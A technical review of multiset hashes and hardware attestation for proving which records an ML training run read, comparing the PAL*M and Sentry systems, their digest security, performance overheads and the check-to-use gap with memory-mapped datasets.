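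These limits are for sets, where every record occurs at most once. If records can repeat, an attacker can also choose the number of copies, and methods for finding short lattice vectors become useful. Maitin-Shepard and colleagues call AdHash "completely impractical" for multisets because the digest would have to be extremely long. Index binding helps by turning the declared dataset into a set, but the limits for sets apply in full only if the training run also reads each record at most once.

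### The digest in *Sentry*

Gan and Ghodsi write that *Sentry*'s 64-byte digest follows the LtHash code in Folly, Facebook's open-source library, but Facebook's digest is 32 times as long. A copy of the Folly code on Hackage (2025), the Haskell package archive, requires a digest to contain at least 1,000 numbers of 16, 20 or 32 bits each, while *Sentry*'s digest has only 32 numbers.

Gan and Ghodsi don't estimate how much work a collision would take. Its absence isn't evidence of an attack, and the formula for adding single large numbers doesn't apply directly to a vector of small ones. Facebook's statement that collisions are infeasible covers the 2 KB digest, so an auditor who wanted to rely on the 64-byte version would need a separate analysis of that length.

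The table compares the lengths. The levels for *PAL\*M* and Bitcoin Core follow from NIST's general guidance.

| Multiset hash | Digest length | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative, 2016 estimate | about 3,200 bits | 128 bits |
| Bitcoin Core's MuHash | 3,072 bits | about 128 bits |
| *PAL\*M* | 2,048 bits | about 112 bits |
| Elliptic curve | about 256 bits | 128 bits |
| Unkeyed sum of 4,096-bit values, sets only | 4,096 bits | 128 bits by the 2√n formula, about 97 with index binding after Tang and colleagues |
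| Facebook's LtHash | 16,384 bits (2 KB) | no figure in Facebook's announcement |
| *Sentry*'s LtHash | 512 bits (64 bytes) | no figure in the paper |

### When does a secret key help?

All of these searches require the attacker to compute the hash values of many records, which a secret key prevents. Clarke and colleagues prove that anyone who finds a collision in their keyed hashes without holding the key can also tell the underlying keyed function apart from a random one. This holds even if the attacker can request digests of multisets they choose. The proof assumes only that the underlying function is pseudorandom, which cryptographers already expect of standard keyed functions, and doesn't need a random oracle.

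The digest can then be short. *Proof-Gated Publication* (Khan, 2026) uses a keyed sum to check that a job writing to a shared database table has written exactly the intended rows. The program hashes each row with HMAC-SHA256, a standard way of combining SHA-256 with a secret key, and adds the results modulo 2^256. Without the key, a sum of this length would have only 32-bit security by the 2√n formula. An independent party, the "Steward", stores the check results so that the team that wrote the data can't delete evidence of a mistake.

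In Khan's tests on tables of up to a million rows, the check caught all 8,000 errors that the test program introduced. This is good evidence that the software detects accidental damage. For deliberate collisions, Khan relies on the proof by Clarke and colleagues.

The key protects the digest only if the trainer doesn't know it. A trainer who knew the key could compute the keyed function like any public one, so Khan's sum would return to 32 bits of security and keyed XOR to none. A processor that checks its own memory can keep the key inside the chip, but in an audit the trainer's own computer produces the second digest, so that computer would have to hold the key where the trainer can't read it. Whoever computes the reference digest would need the same key, and a leak from either place would end the protection.

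The public functions in *Sentry* and *PAL\*M* have no secret key to leak, but they need a longer digest or slower arithmetic. The proofs for these keyless hashes already assume that the attacker can compute h for any record.

### Quantum computers and new mathematics

In 1994 Peter Shor described an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer compute discrete logarithms efficiently. It works both modulo a prime and on elliptic curves. Using longer numbers would not restore a comfortable security margin, because the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with their length.

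The security proofs for *PAL\*M*'s hash and for the curve hashes would then guarantee nothing. Collisions might still be hard to find, because the proofs only show how to compute discrete logarithms from collisions, not how to find collisions from discrete logarithms. Bellare and Micciancio wrote in 1997 that they knew of no way to find collisions in their multiplicative hash even if discrete logarithms were easy. But they wrote this five years before Wagner's paper, and an auditor would be unwise to rely on it.

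Vector addition is less exposed to quantum attacks, since nobody has found an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problem its security relies on. The keyed hashes don't depend on discrete logarithms either. Known quantum methods speed up the search for a secret key, but finding a 256-bit key would still take on the order of 2^128 steps.

A collision found years after a training run doesn't change which records the run read, but it could matter if the auditor holds only the digest and asks for the data later. The trainer could then hand over a different dataset with the same digest. A reference digest still in use for new runs would need replacing.

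Mathematical advances could weaken the same assumptions without a quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI reported finding cryptographic weaknesses in a joint statement in December 2026, but they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses relate to discrete logarithms or any other assumption behind a multiset hash. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but both rescheduled their own move to NIST's post-quantum standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

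The two main standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattice problems related to the one behind LtHash. The companies' assurance that the standards are unaffected is mildly encouraging for lattice-based hashing in general. But the standards use their own carefully chosen parameters, so their security is only weak evidence about the security of a digest of 32 or 1,024 small numbers.

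## How has such a digest been built into training runs, and what does it cost?

Even if a multiset hash is hard to forge, an auditor learns something from it only if the program hashes the records that the model actually receives. *PAL\*M* and *Sentry* both hash the data as the training code reads it. *PAL\*M* produces evidence for an outsider who distrusts the trainer, while *Sentry* protects an honest user against someone who tampers with a dataset before it reaches the user's GPU.

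### *PAL\*M*: from request to signed report

Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the attacker owns the computer, controls the virtual machine manager (the software that starts and runs virtual machines), and can change the disk, the network traffic and any memory outside the protected area. They trust the processor, Intel's TDX module and the GPU. They exclude physical attacks on the chips, and attacks that infer secrets from running time would need separate defences.

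Training runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory TDX protects from the rest of the host. The attacker's own software starts this machine, but the TDX module hashes the machine's image at launch. A trainer who loads an altered image therefore gets a validly signed report with the wrong hash.

The GPU needs similar treatment because it isn't trusted at first. The virtual machine manager assigns the H100 directly to the protected virtual machine, and the GPU issues a token that describes its firmware and settings, including whether its confidential computing mode is on. *PAL\*M* adds this token to the evidence. If a trainer substitutes a GPU without this protection, the auditor can see that the token is missing.

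A training run then goes through these steps:

1. Someone whom the paper calls the initiator asks the trainer's machine to train a model. The request contains a challenge and the inputs. For large inputs, it can instead name a repository to download from, or a dataset that the trainer already holds.
2. The host saves everything to its disk, where the attacker can still change it.
3. The program in the protected machine reads the model architecture and the training configuration into protected memory and hashes them there. If the attacker has changed them on the disk, the hashes will differ from the expected ones.
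4. The program trains the model on the GPU, and hashes each record as it samples it.
5. It hashes the finished model.
6. It passes the challenge and all the hashes to the TDX module. The processor combines them with the hash of the machine's image and computes a message authentication code, a checksum that only someone with a secret key can produce. The key never leaves the hardware.
7. The virtual machine manager carries this report to the quoting enclave, a small protected program from Intel. The enclave recomputes the checksum, which reveals any change on the way, and then signs the contents. The signed result is called a quote.
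8. The initiator receives the quote and gives it to the auditor.

The auditor first checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the GPU's token and the hashes of the machine's image and the TDX module with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA. It makes sense to look at the dataset digest only after these checks. In the slides *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan, one of the designers of *PAL\*M*, suggests thinking of a quote as a certificate that something came from software with a certain hash.

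The auditor doesn't have to be present during the run, and any number of auditors can check the same quote. But an auditor who arrives months later can't send a fresh challenge, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp. The trained model can stay secret because the quote contains only the model's hash.

### One running product

Step 4 uses the multiset hash. Suppose the training code samples record number 7,012. The program requests that record from disk and copies the bytes it receives into protected memory. It hashes those bytes together with the number 7,012, multiplies the running product by the result, and passes the record to the model. The program repeats this for every record because an attacker can change a memory-mapped file between reads.

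The product takes up 256 bytes, whether the dataset has a thousand records or a billion. After the last record, the product is the final digest, and the auditor compares it with the reference digest. The method suits operations that read every record exactly once.

Anyone who wants to reimplement the hash should use the revised version of the paper. The first version, from January 2026, names the multiplicative hash of Clarke and colleagues but gives the formula for their vector-addition hash. The revised version specifies the 2,048-bit prime and defines the digest as a product.

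The quote for a training run contains the dataset digest and separate hashes of the training configuration, the model architecture and the finished model. The configuration hash covers the hyperparameters, the settings that control how the model learns. Without the hash of the finished model, a trainer could present a quote from a clean run with a different model.

In the January version, the definition of training names the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, as an input. But the tokenizer's hash appears only in the list for fine-tuning, not in the list for training. The records in the GPT-2 experiment are sequences of token numbers, so an auditor who doesn't know the tokenizer can't tell what text they represent.

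### *Sentry*: a running sum for each supplier

Gan and Ghodsi consider attackers who could change a dataset on its way to or from a hub (a site such as Hugging Face that hosts datasets and models), on the hub itself, or on the user's own disk. They mention an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance. They also describe datasets published as lists of web addresses, where anyone who registers an expired domain can decide what later users download from it.

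Gan and Ghodsi want the check to run every time someone loads the data, because insiders can change files after a user has checked them. That is practical only if the check is fast. Ordinary signing software hashes files on the main processor, which takes up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. This also requires the data to pass through the main processor's memory, so the user loses the benefit of NVIDIA's GPUDirect technology, which can load data from storage straight into GPU memory.

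The supplier's part of *Sentry* builds on Sigstore, a system for signing software that ties each signature to an identity and keeps a public log. The supplier hashes every sample, adds up the hashes with LtHash, signs the total and uploads it with the data. The hashes cover the raw data before any encoding for storage, so for a picture the supplier hashes the array of colour values, not the compressed file.

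On the user's side, *Sentry* adds one step to NVIDIA's data-loading library, which already decodes and transforms data on the GPU. For every batch, the program does the following:

1. It loads the batch into GPU memory.
2. It sorts the samples by their supplier labels, using a lookup table.
3. It hashes the samples in parallel and adds up the hashes for each supplier.
4. It adds each of these batch totals to the running sum for that supplier.
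5. It passes the batch on for cropping, rotation or whatever else the user has specified, and then to the model.

Hashing has to come before the transformations, because a randomly cropped image has different bytes from the one the supplier signed. After the last batch, each running sum should equal the total the supplier signed. The GPU then verifies all suppliers' signatures at the same time.

A user who trains on records as they load finds out about a tampered one only after the model has learned from it, and then has to discard that training. *PAL\*M* has the same problem because it produces its quote only after training ends.

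Gan and Ghodsi use index binding for model weights but don't mention it for dataset samples. The order in which the supplier stored the samples may not matter to a user who shuffles them anyway.

### Two kinds of trust

The two systems make nearly opposite assumptions about whoever runs them. *Sentry* can trust its user, because a user who cheated would deceive nobody else. *PAL\*M* assumes that the person who controls the machine might cheat, and most of its design keeps that person away from the running product and the signing key. Gan and Ghodsi note that running *Sentry* in a protected GPU environment would make it less dependent on the user, but they did not build this.

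If a check fails, a *Sentry* user learns which supplier's data has changed. *PAL\*M* computes a single product for the whole dataset, so if the dataset combines several sources, an auditor can't tell from a mismatch which source is responsible. The auditor can multiply the suppliers' own digests together only if each supplier numbered its records as they appear in the combined dataset.

*PAL\*M* hashes on the main processor, inside the protected virtual machine, before the data goes to the GPU, while *Sentry* hashes on the GPU. The choice of processor and the choice of hash each explain much of the difference in the overhead that the two papers report, since a 2,048-bit product takes far more arithmetic than adding 32 small numbers.

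### What *PAL\*M* adds to a run

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested *PAL\*M* on a machine with an Intel Xeon Silver 4514Y processor and an H100 with 94 GB of memory. The protected virtual machine had 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results. Their baseline is the same task in the same protected virtual machine without *PAL\*M*, so the figures leave out the overhead of TDX itself, which a trainer now using unprotected hardware would have to add.

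The table gives the running times in minutes. The last two columns follow from those times.

| Task | Dataset access | Without *PAL\*M* | With *PAL\*M* | Share of total time | Rise over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | In memory | 401.60 | 401.65 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2 | Memory-mapped | 401.20 | 425.03 | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | Memory-mapped | 258.07 | 261.74 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
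| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | Memory-mapped | 361.82 | 369.56 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning Phi-4-Mini | Memory-mapped | 168.16 | 170.48 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | Memory-mapped | 7.80 | 8.78 | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Attribute statistics | Memory-mapped | 331.73 | 576.97 | 42.5% | 73.9% |

Llama, Gemma and Phi are language models with four to eight billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Attribute statistics describe how a property, such as word length, is distributed across a dataset. A regulator might use them to check that the dataset is representative.

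Chantasantitam and colleagues report overhead as a share of the total time, including hashing, which makes large overheads look smaller than they would as a share of the baseline. Calculating the attribute statistics took 331.73 minutes without *PAL\*M* and 576.97 with it. The extra 245.24 minutes are 42.5% of the total but 74% of the baseline. In general, a share s of the total is a rise of s / (1 − s) over the baseline. The two figures are nearly the same for small overheads, such as the 5.6% and 5.9% for training.

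The paper puts the overhead of hashing during fine-tuning at 2.27% or less. The 2.27% figure is for Phi-4-Mini, but the running times for that model give about 1.4%. By the running times, Gemma-3-4B has the highest overhead, at 2.1%.

Memory mapping saves memory but slows hashing, and the slowdown is clearest in GPT-2 training. All the hashing took 2.27 seconds with the dataset in memory and 23.86 minutes with it on disk, about 630 times as long. Memory use fell from 2.74 GB to 0.04 GB. For fine-tuning, it fell from 85–88 MB to 4 MB.

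A trainer with 128 GB of memory wouldn't make that trade for a dataset of this size. Every dataset in the experiments would have fitted in the protected machine's memory, including the largest, BookCorpus, which took up 5.47 GB in the first version's tests. The experiments therefore measure the overhead of hashing well, but they don't test how the system performs when a dataset of several hundred gigabytes has to stay on disk.

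### Why the number of records matters

Hashing takes between 2.29 and 2.57 milliseconds per record, regardless of how the record is then used. The relative overhead therefore depends mainly on how long the other work on each record takes. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B takes about 300 milliseconds per record, so the extra 2.4 milliseconds add less than 1%. Calculating the attribute statistics without *PAL\*M* takes only about 2.2 milliseconds per record for each worker, which is less than the hashing itself.

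(A worker here is one of several processes that load data in parallel. The attribute statistics used eight of them.)

SHA-256 can account for hardly any of those 2.4 milliseconds, since it hashed the whole tokenized dataset in a couple of seconds. Chantasantitam and colleagues attribute the time to a modular exponentiation and a multiplication with 2,048-bit numbers for every record. The exponentiation is the slower of the two.

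The time per record stayed nearly constant even though the records differed greatly in length, so the same text takes less time to hash if the trainer cuts it into fewer, longer records. BookCorpus, for example, had 74 million records, since each of the eight workers processed 9.25 million; the paper mistakenly gives this figure as the number of unpublished novels. Hashing these short records one by one for the attribute statistics took each worker about 390 minutes. For training, the researchers first joined the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each worker had only about 572,000 records to hash and finished in less than 24 minutes.

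Hashing took 390 minutes, but the attribute statistics took only 245 minutes longer because the workers load records in advance, so some of the hashing happens while the program would have been waiting anyway. In model training, hashing can lengthen the run by more than the time it takes. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, hashing took just over two minutes, but the run was almost eight minutes longer. They suspect that the GPU sometimes stood idle because the next records weren't ready.

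The first version of the paper gave a much higher overhead for the attribute statistics, 67.95% of the total time, and Asokan repeats this figure in the slides. The total running time was almost the same as in the revised version, at 577.45 minutes, but the baseline was only 185.06 minutes, which is exactly the total minus the time for hashing and attestation. That subtraction ignores the overlap between hashing and loading, so the revised baseline of 331.73 minutes is better.

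Some of this overhead arises only once. A quote about a dataset's statistics stays valid for every later use of that dataset. So does a quote that links the multiset digest to an ordinary file hash, which an auditor needs if the supplier published only the file hash. Producing that link took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, so the full dataset would take over nine hours at the same rate. When the same hundredth was prepared for training, overhead made up 37.64% of the total time, so preparation took about 60% longer than it would have without the overhead.

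In the attribute statistics test, replacing the 2,048-bit prime with the NIST elliptic curve P-256 cut the hashing overhead by 47.41%. That figure is for finding points on the curve by trial and error, which suits only public datasets. It doesn't apply to methods that take a constant number of steps, such as the one by Maitin-Shepard and colleagues.

The other hashes in the quote also take time to compute. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, needs no dataset, but *PAL\*M* still lengthened the quantization of Llama-3.1-8B from 774 to 813 seconds, mostly because it hashed the model. Creating the quote itself takes only about a second.

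These figures are for one processor and one GPU. Large models train on many GPUs, which *PAL\*M* doesn't yet support. In principle, each machine could hash its own part of the dataset. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave this to future work, since the auditor would then have to check many quotes and account for machines that might be compromised.

### What *Sentry* saves

Gan and Ghodsi compared *Sentry* with checking the same data on the main processor, whereas Chantasantitam and colleagues compared *PAL\*M* with no checking at all. Because the baselines differ, the first paper reports speedups and the second reports slowdowns, and their results can't be compared directly.

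The tests used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. The baseline, a Sigstore-based pipeline, ran on a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX. The training sets were the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and about 40,000 text samples from HellaSwag, a test of whether language models can complete everyday descriptions sensibly. The researchers divided each dataset among 16 simulated suppliers.

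*Sentry* processed CIFAR-10 up to 27 times as fast as the baseline and HellaSwag up to 10 times as fast. These figures cover the whole data pipeline, including loading, transformations, hashing and signature checks. Gan and Ghodsi also report a speedup of up to 180 times for datasets, but only for authentication.

Faster hashing can explain only a small part of the 27-fold speedup. With batches of 32 samples, authentication took up 41% of the baseline's running time on CIFAR-10, so removing it entirely would have made the baseline only about 1.7 times as fast. On HellaSwag, where the share was 76%, removing it would have made the baseline about 4.2 times as fast. The rest of the gain must come from the other stages of the pipeline, which *Sentry* also moves to the GPU.

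For a user who already loads data on the GPU, the more useful figure is the share of *Sentry*'s pipeline time spent on authentication, which was 13% for CIFAR-10 and 5% for HellaSwag with batches of 32. Authentication would take a smaller share of a complete training run, because the pipeline times don't include the training. Gan and Ghodsi don't report how much *Sentry* lengthens a training run.

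Going from one supplier to 128 increased the authentication time by only 15%, and verifying all 128 signatures took 128 milliseconds. Storing a digest and a supplier label for every sample increased the size of CIFAR-10 by 6.5% and HellaSwag by 5%.

Loading was the slowest stage, taking up to 84% of the pipeline's running time. The test machine ran GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that still sends data through the main processor's memory. Gan and Ghodsi expect faster loading on systems with full GPUDirect support. Hashing would then take up a larger share of the running time.

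Both datasets are small. The CIFAR-10 training images total about 154 MB, and language models train on many thousands of times as much text. *Sentry*'s design doesn't limit it to small datasets, since the running sums stay the same size and the GPU hashes one batch at a time. But the published timings apply only to the 64-byte digest, and a digest as long as Facebook's would require adding 32 times as many numbers.

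### Code and later versions

Gan and Ghodsi first uploaded *Sentry*'s code to Zenodo, a public research archive, on August 19, 2025, before presenting the paper at a conference that October. They uploaded a second version on August 25, and Zenodo lists a newer one. The code works only with NVIDIA GPUs, although the researchers believe others could convert it for AMD and Intel hardware.

Chantasantitam and colleagues promise to release the *PAL\*M* code after peer review. Until then, outsiders can't check details such as how the program turns a SHA-256 digest into a number modulo the prime, or repeat the timings on larger datasets.

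The most recent account of *PAL\*M* is Chantasantitam's master's thesis, *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems* (August 2026). It also presents a second system, EVOLVE, to address a weakness that *PAL\*M* shares with other systems of its kind. Attestation records what software the machine started with, so it can miss an attack on the running program, such as one that corrupts a model's weights in memory. EVOLVE monitors the program while it runs and checks that only the intended part of it changes the output. Chantasantitam tested EVOLVE on a program that chooses which of several classifiers should handle an input, a much smaller job than training a language model.

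## What changes when the dataset is memory-mapped?

*PAL\*M* hashes memory-mapped records one at a time, which is slow. Hashing the whole file once before training would be much faster, but it would prove less, because memory-mapped data stays on a disk that the trainer controls until the program reads it, and the file can change after it has been hashed.

### How a file becomes memory

Programs usually read a file by asking the operating system to copy part of it into memory. With memory mapping, the operating system does this automatically, in pages, which are blocks of a fixed size, typically 4,096 bytes:

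1. The program asks the operating system to map the file. The system sets aside a range of memory addresses for it and returns the first one. It doesn't have to load any data yet.
2. The program reads from one of these addresses. If that page isn't in memory, the processor pauses the program (a "page fault") while the operating system fetches the page from the disk.
3. The program carries on as if the data had been there all along. Later reads from the same page use the copy in memory.
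4. When memory fills up, the operating system drops some pages to make room.
5. If the program needs a dropped page again, the system loads it from the disk a second time.

The program isn't involved in the last two steps because the operating system loads and drops pages automatically, as Crotty, Leis and Pavlo explain in *Are You Sure You Want to Use MMAP in Your Database Management System?*. A Linux program can check which pages are currently in memory. It can also ask for the whole file to be loaded in advance, but according to the Linux man-pages' entry *mmap(2)*, the request to map the file succeeds even if this loading fails. A separate call locks pages in memory, but locking a whole dataset takes as much memory as loading it.

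Pages don't line up with records. Suppose a file contains only CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 bytes each. The first page holds the first image and a third of the second, and the rest of the second image is on the next page. When the program has read only the first image, part of the second is already in memory, but the rest still has to come from the disk. A record can therefore combine bytes that the system loaded at different times.

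### Why training libraries map their data

Hugging Face's Datasets library stores datasets on disk in Apache Arrow format and memory-maps the files. In an example from Hugging Face's *Datasets 🤝 Arrow*, opening the 18 GB English Wikipedia dataset takes only about 50 MB of memory. The example measures memory before the program reads through the articles, so it doesn't show how much memory a full pass needs. That pass took about 32 seconds.

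Hugging Face's library maps datasets by default. Hugging Face's *Loading a Dataset* explains that the library copies a dataset into memory only if it is smaller than a set limit, which is zero unless the user changes it. If the user raises the limit, the same line of code can load a small dataset into memory and map a large one. Hugging Face's *Cache management* recommends copying data into memory for speed if it fits.

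In *PAL\*M*'s GPT-2 training run, memory-mapping the dataset cut its memory use by more than 98%. When eight processes calculated attribute statistics in parallel, mapping reduced memory use only from 5.47 GB to 4.33 GB.

### What the operating system promises

Linux offers two main kinds of mapping. With a shared mapping, a change made by one process is visible to every process that maps the same part of the file, and the system writes the change to the file. With a private mapping, a process's changes stay in its own memory and never reach the file.

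On Linux, a private mapping is not guaranteed to be a snapshot of the file. According to the Linux man-pages, whether later changes to the file show up in the mapping is "unspecified". In practice they could, at least in 2003. In *Re: mmap(MAP_PRIVATE) question*, a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Lokier (2003) explained that a private mapping uses the system's shared copy of a page until the program writes to that page, and the program then gets its own copy. Training code that only reads its data would keep using the shared copy.

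Linux also does not specify what happens to the affected pages if a mapped file grows or shrinks. A program that reads a page beyond the end of the file gets an error signal, which normally terminates it. Linux once had an option that prevented other programs from writing to a mapped file, but it now ignores this option because people could use it for denial-of-service attacks.

These rules apply to programs that run on the same operating system. In *PAL\*M*, the training program has its own operating system inside the protected virtual machine, and the machine's owner can change the disk from outside. That operating system can't block such a change and may not notice it. Pages already loaded into protected memory are safe, but when the system loads a new page or reloads one it dropped, it gets whatever the disk supplies at that moment.

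### The check-to-use gap

A hash of the whole file covers only the bytes that the program read while hashing, not the bytes it reads later. Security researchers call this problem TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"). The GPT-2 run with mapped data took just over seven hours, so if the program had hashed the file at the start, the last records would have reached the model about seven hours after the check.

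The hash of a very large file may not match the file's contents at any single moment. At the speed in the Wikipedia example, about 4.8 gigabits a second, reading the 800 GB of the Pile once would take about 22 minutes. If the file changed during that time, the hash could include data from the start of the file before the change and from the end after it.

Attestation doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the genuine program, running on genuine hardware, hashes a mapped file, and the file changes before the program trains on it. The signed report would still correctly identify the program and state the hash. The auditor could verify the report and find that the hash matches the declared dataset, even though the model was trained on different data.

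If the whole dataset fits into protected memory, the program can avoid this gap by loading the dataset first and then hashing the loaded copy. Hashing the file on disk and loading it afterwards would leave a gap between the two steps.

Linux's fs-verity feature deals with the same problem in the file system. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, it checks data again each time the system loads it, unlike a hash computed in advance, so a malicious disk can't change the file unnoticed.

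Data can also be changed between preparation and training. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Trying to figure out when is a dataset stored in memory?* explains that the Datasets library saves the results of some operations, such as filtering, to disk. A program could therefore check the original text, tokenize it, and leave the tokens on an untrusted disk until training begins. Chantasantitam and colleagues handle this by including digests of both the original and the prepared dataset in the evidence about preparation. The auditor can then compare the digest of the prepared data with the one from the training run.

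### Does *Atlas* leave this gap open?

Chantasantitam and colleagues criticise an earlier system, *Atlas*, for hashing whole files, which they argue creates a check-to-use gap when a program samples records during training. They don't report testing *Atlas*, so their criticism is based on its designers' description.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a system for tracing a model's history from data preparation to deployment. The system treats the training dataset, like the model's weights and settings, as an "artifact". The company training the model runs a client program that hashes every artifact entering or leaving a stage of the process. A verification service compares the hashes of incoming artifacts with known good values. At the end of each stage, the client signs a record of what happened, including the hashes.

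This fits the description of whole-file hashing. Spoczynski and colleagues claim only that these hashes reveal tampering between stages. Training is a single stage, so the claim doesn't cover a dataset that changes during training.

But *Atlas* has other protections. The training code runs in a trusted execution environment, and Spoczynski and colleagues write that the client "continuously verifies new inputs" and monitors the run. They don't say whether this includes checking each record as the training code reads it, and they don't discuss memory mapping or random sampling. There is a gap if the code hashes a file on the operator's disk and then maps it, but not if it loads the whole dataset into protected memory before hashing. The criticism is therefore sound for mapped datasets, but it may not apply to *Atlas*.

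*Atlas* also saves time by not rehashing artifacts that haven't changed. Together with parallel processing, this cut verification time by up to half in preliminary tests. Skipping the rehash is safe only if the client can reliably tell that an artifact hasn't changed, which is difficult when the file is on someone else's disk. Spoczynski and colleagues don't explain how the client does this.

Chantasantitam and colleagues' other objection is that *Atlas* doesn't cover what happens on the GPU. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that GPU attestation was still a challenge, and expect confidential GPU computing to allow fuller coverage. *Atlas* aims to prove that a model went through the expected stages, while *PAL\*M* aims to prove that a particular output came from particular inputs.

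### Hashing each record as it arrives

*PAL\*M* avoids the seven-hour gap by hashing each record when the training code samples it. Earlier changes to the file then don't matter, because the digest covers what the program received.

Even if the program hashes each record when it samples it, a much shorter gap could remain between hashing and training. If the program reads the mapped file again to train on the record, the operating system may have dropped the page in the meantime and have to reload it from disk. The disk could then supply different bytes, and the digest would describe data that the model never saw. Hashing at sampling therefore works only if the program trains on the same bytes it hashed. The program can ensure this by copying the record into protected memory outside the mapping, then using that copy for both hashing and training.

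Chantasantitam and colleagues write that *PAL\*M* hashes each input only after it is in protected memory, so they conclude that the auditor can be sure the run used the inputs in the report. That conclusion holds if the training code then uses the data that the program hashed.

The formal analysis assumes that the program hashes and trains on the same copy of each item. The model is written for Tamarin, a tool that checks whether an attacker could break a protocol's security properties. In the version for memory-mapped datasets, the program requests an item by number and receives the answer through a channel that the attacker controls. The next rule trains on this one answer and adds it to the multiset. Because the hashed data and the training data have the same name in the model, they can't differ. The analysis therefore applies to software that uses a single copy for both steps, but it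 can't show that the actual Python code does so.

Chantasantitam and colleagues leave the handling of memory-mapped data to the implementation. Their prototype uses PyTorch and Hugging Face Datasets, which is built on the Arrow format. Arrow supports "zero-copy reads", which let a program use data where it already is, possibly in the mapped file itself. It can also pass data to PyTorch without copying it. Hugging Face Datasets can also convert records into ordinary Python objects, which creates a new copy in memory. The paper doesn't specify which method the prototype uses, or whether the hashing and training code share the result.

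None of this is evidence that the prototype has a gap. But an auditor would need to know how the code handles each record, because attestation only identifies the program that ran. *Sentry* depends less on such details because the GPU hashes each batch in its own memory, and the same batch then goes to the model.

### The memory checker from 2003

Clarke and colleagues designed their multiset hashes for a similar problem, in which a trustworthy processor uses external memory that an attacker might control. A small checker inside the processor can store a few values safely. The memory works correctly if every read returns the value that the checker last wrote to that address.

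Storing a message authentication code with each value, computed from the value and its address, doesn't prevent what Clarke and colleagues call a replay attack. The attacker can't forge a code for a new value, but can put back an old value together with its old code, and the pair will still pass the check.

Their checker instead keeps two multiset hashes, one of everything it has written and one of everything it has read, along with a counter. It stores a time stamp next to each value in memory and uses two basic operations:

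- **Writing:** The checker stores the value with the current counter reading as its time stamp. It adds the address, value and time stamp to the write hash.
- **Reading:** The checker fetches the value and its time stamp, and adds them to the read hash with the address. If the counter isn't already higher than this time stamp, the checker raises it to one more than the time stamp.

When the processor loads a value, the checker reads it and immediately writes it back with a new time stamp. When the processor stores a new value, the checker reads the old one first and then writes the new one. At the end, the checker reads every address once. If memory has worked correctly, the checker has read back each write exactly once, so the two hashes match.

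Here is an example with two addresses. Each entry gives the address, the value and the time stamp.

| Step | Added to the read hash | Added to the write hash |
|---|---|---|
| Set both addresses to 0 | | (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) |
| Store 5 at address 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 5, 1) |
| Load address 1 | (1, 5, 1) | (1, 5, 2) |
| Final pass | (1, 5, 2) and (2, 0, 0) | |

Both columns contain the same four entries. Suppose the memory instead returns the old value, 0, with its old time stamp in the third step. The read hash then includes (1, 0, 0) twice, while the write hash includes it only once. The counter has already moved past 0, so no later write can add the missing entry, and the hashes won't match at the end.

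Without time stamps, the memory could return a value before the checker had written it, and return the old value later. The totals might still match, even though both reads were wrong. With time stamps, a value returned too early has no matching entry in the write hash, and the checker will never add one. Clarke and colleagues prove that if the memory returns incorrect data, the multisets of reads and writes must differ. An attacker can therefore avoid detection only by finding a collision in the multiset hash.

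Manuel Blum and colleagues introduced this way of checking memory in the 1990s. Their hash functions could detect random errors but not deliberate attacks. Their checker raised the counter on every write, so no entry could occur twice in the write hash. Clarke and colleagues raise the counter only when necessary, which keeps the time stamps shorter. But an attacker can lower a time stamp in memory and cause the checker to write the same entry more than once, so this version needs a hash that is secure for multisets, not just for sets.

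The checker also meets the condition that *PAL\*M* leaves to its implementation. It fetches each value from memory once per load, and it both adds that value to the read hash and passes it to the processor.

### Why a read-only dataset is simpler

The correct content of a processor's memory depends on what the processor last wrote there, so the checker has to build the write hash as the program runs. A dataset shouldn't change during training, so each record number has only one correct record, and someone the auditor trusts can compute a reference digest before the run. This digest replaces the write hash, and the record number replaces the address. Time stamps aren't necessary because no record has an older version that the disk could return instead.

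The training program therefore never has to write to the dataset. The file can stay as the supplier published it, and several processes can read it at the same time. With the 2003 checker, each read would also write a new time stamp to the disk.

But writing values back lets the processor load the same address any number of times, because each new entry in the write hash matches the next read. In *PAL\*M*, the reference digest stays fixed during the run, and reading a record a second time multiplies the running product by a value that the reference digest doesn't include. The comparison therefore works only if the run reads every record exactly once. A run that does so doesn't need the checker's separate final pass either.

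## What does the published proof guarantee, and under which conditions?

A run that reads every record exactly once, and receives the right data each time, ends with the reference digest. An auditor needs the converse, that if the digests match, the program must have received the right data. Chantasantitam and colleagues prove this in Theorem D.1 of their paper, against an attacker who controls the disk.

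### The theorem

Let the declared dataset consist of the records d[1] to d[n]. The training program makes n reads. In read i, it asks for record number pᵢ and receives some bytes rᵢ, which may or may not be the right ones. It then multiplies the running product by the hash of the pair (pᵢ, rᵢ). Suppose that at the end

MSH({(p₁, r₁), …, (pₙ, rₙ)}) = MSH({(1, d[1]), …, (n, d[n])})

where MSH is the multiset hash and the right-hand side is the reference digest. Then rᵢ = d[pᵢ] for every i, unless the attacker has found a collision in the multiset hash. In other words, every request returned the record with that number.

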